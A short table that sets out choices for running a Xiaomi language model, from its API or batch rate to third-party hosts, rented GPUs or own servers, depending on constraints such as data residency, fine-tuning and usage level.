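| Constraint | Light or irregular use | Servers busy day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None | Xiaomi's API | Xiaomi's API, unless a server costs less than $23 an hour in total |
| Results can wait | Xiaomi's batch rate | batch rate, or spot GPUs if interruptions are acceptable |
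| No processing on Chinese servers | third-party host | third-party host or reserved deployment |
| Fine-tuned model | GPUs rented by the hour | reserved deployment or own servers |
| Fixed version for years | stored copy of the weights, GPUs rented when needed | reserved deployment or own servers |
| Data may not leave the building | one small server with Flash, if it is good enough | own servers with Pro |
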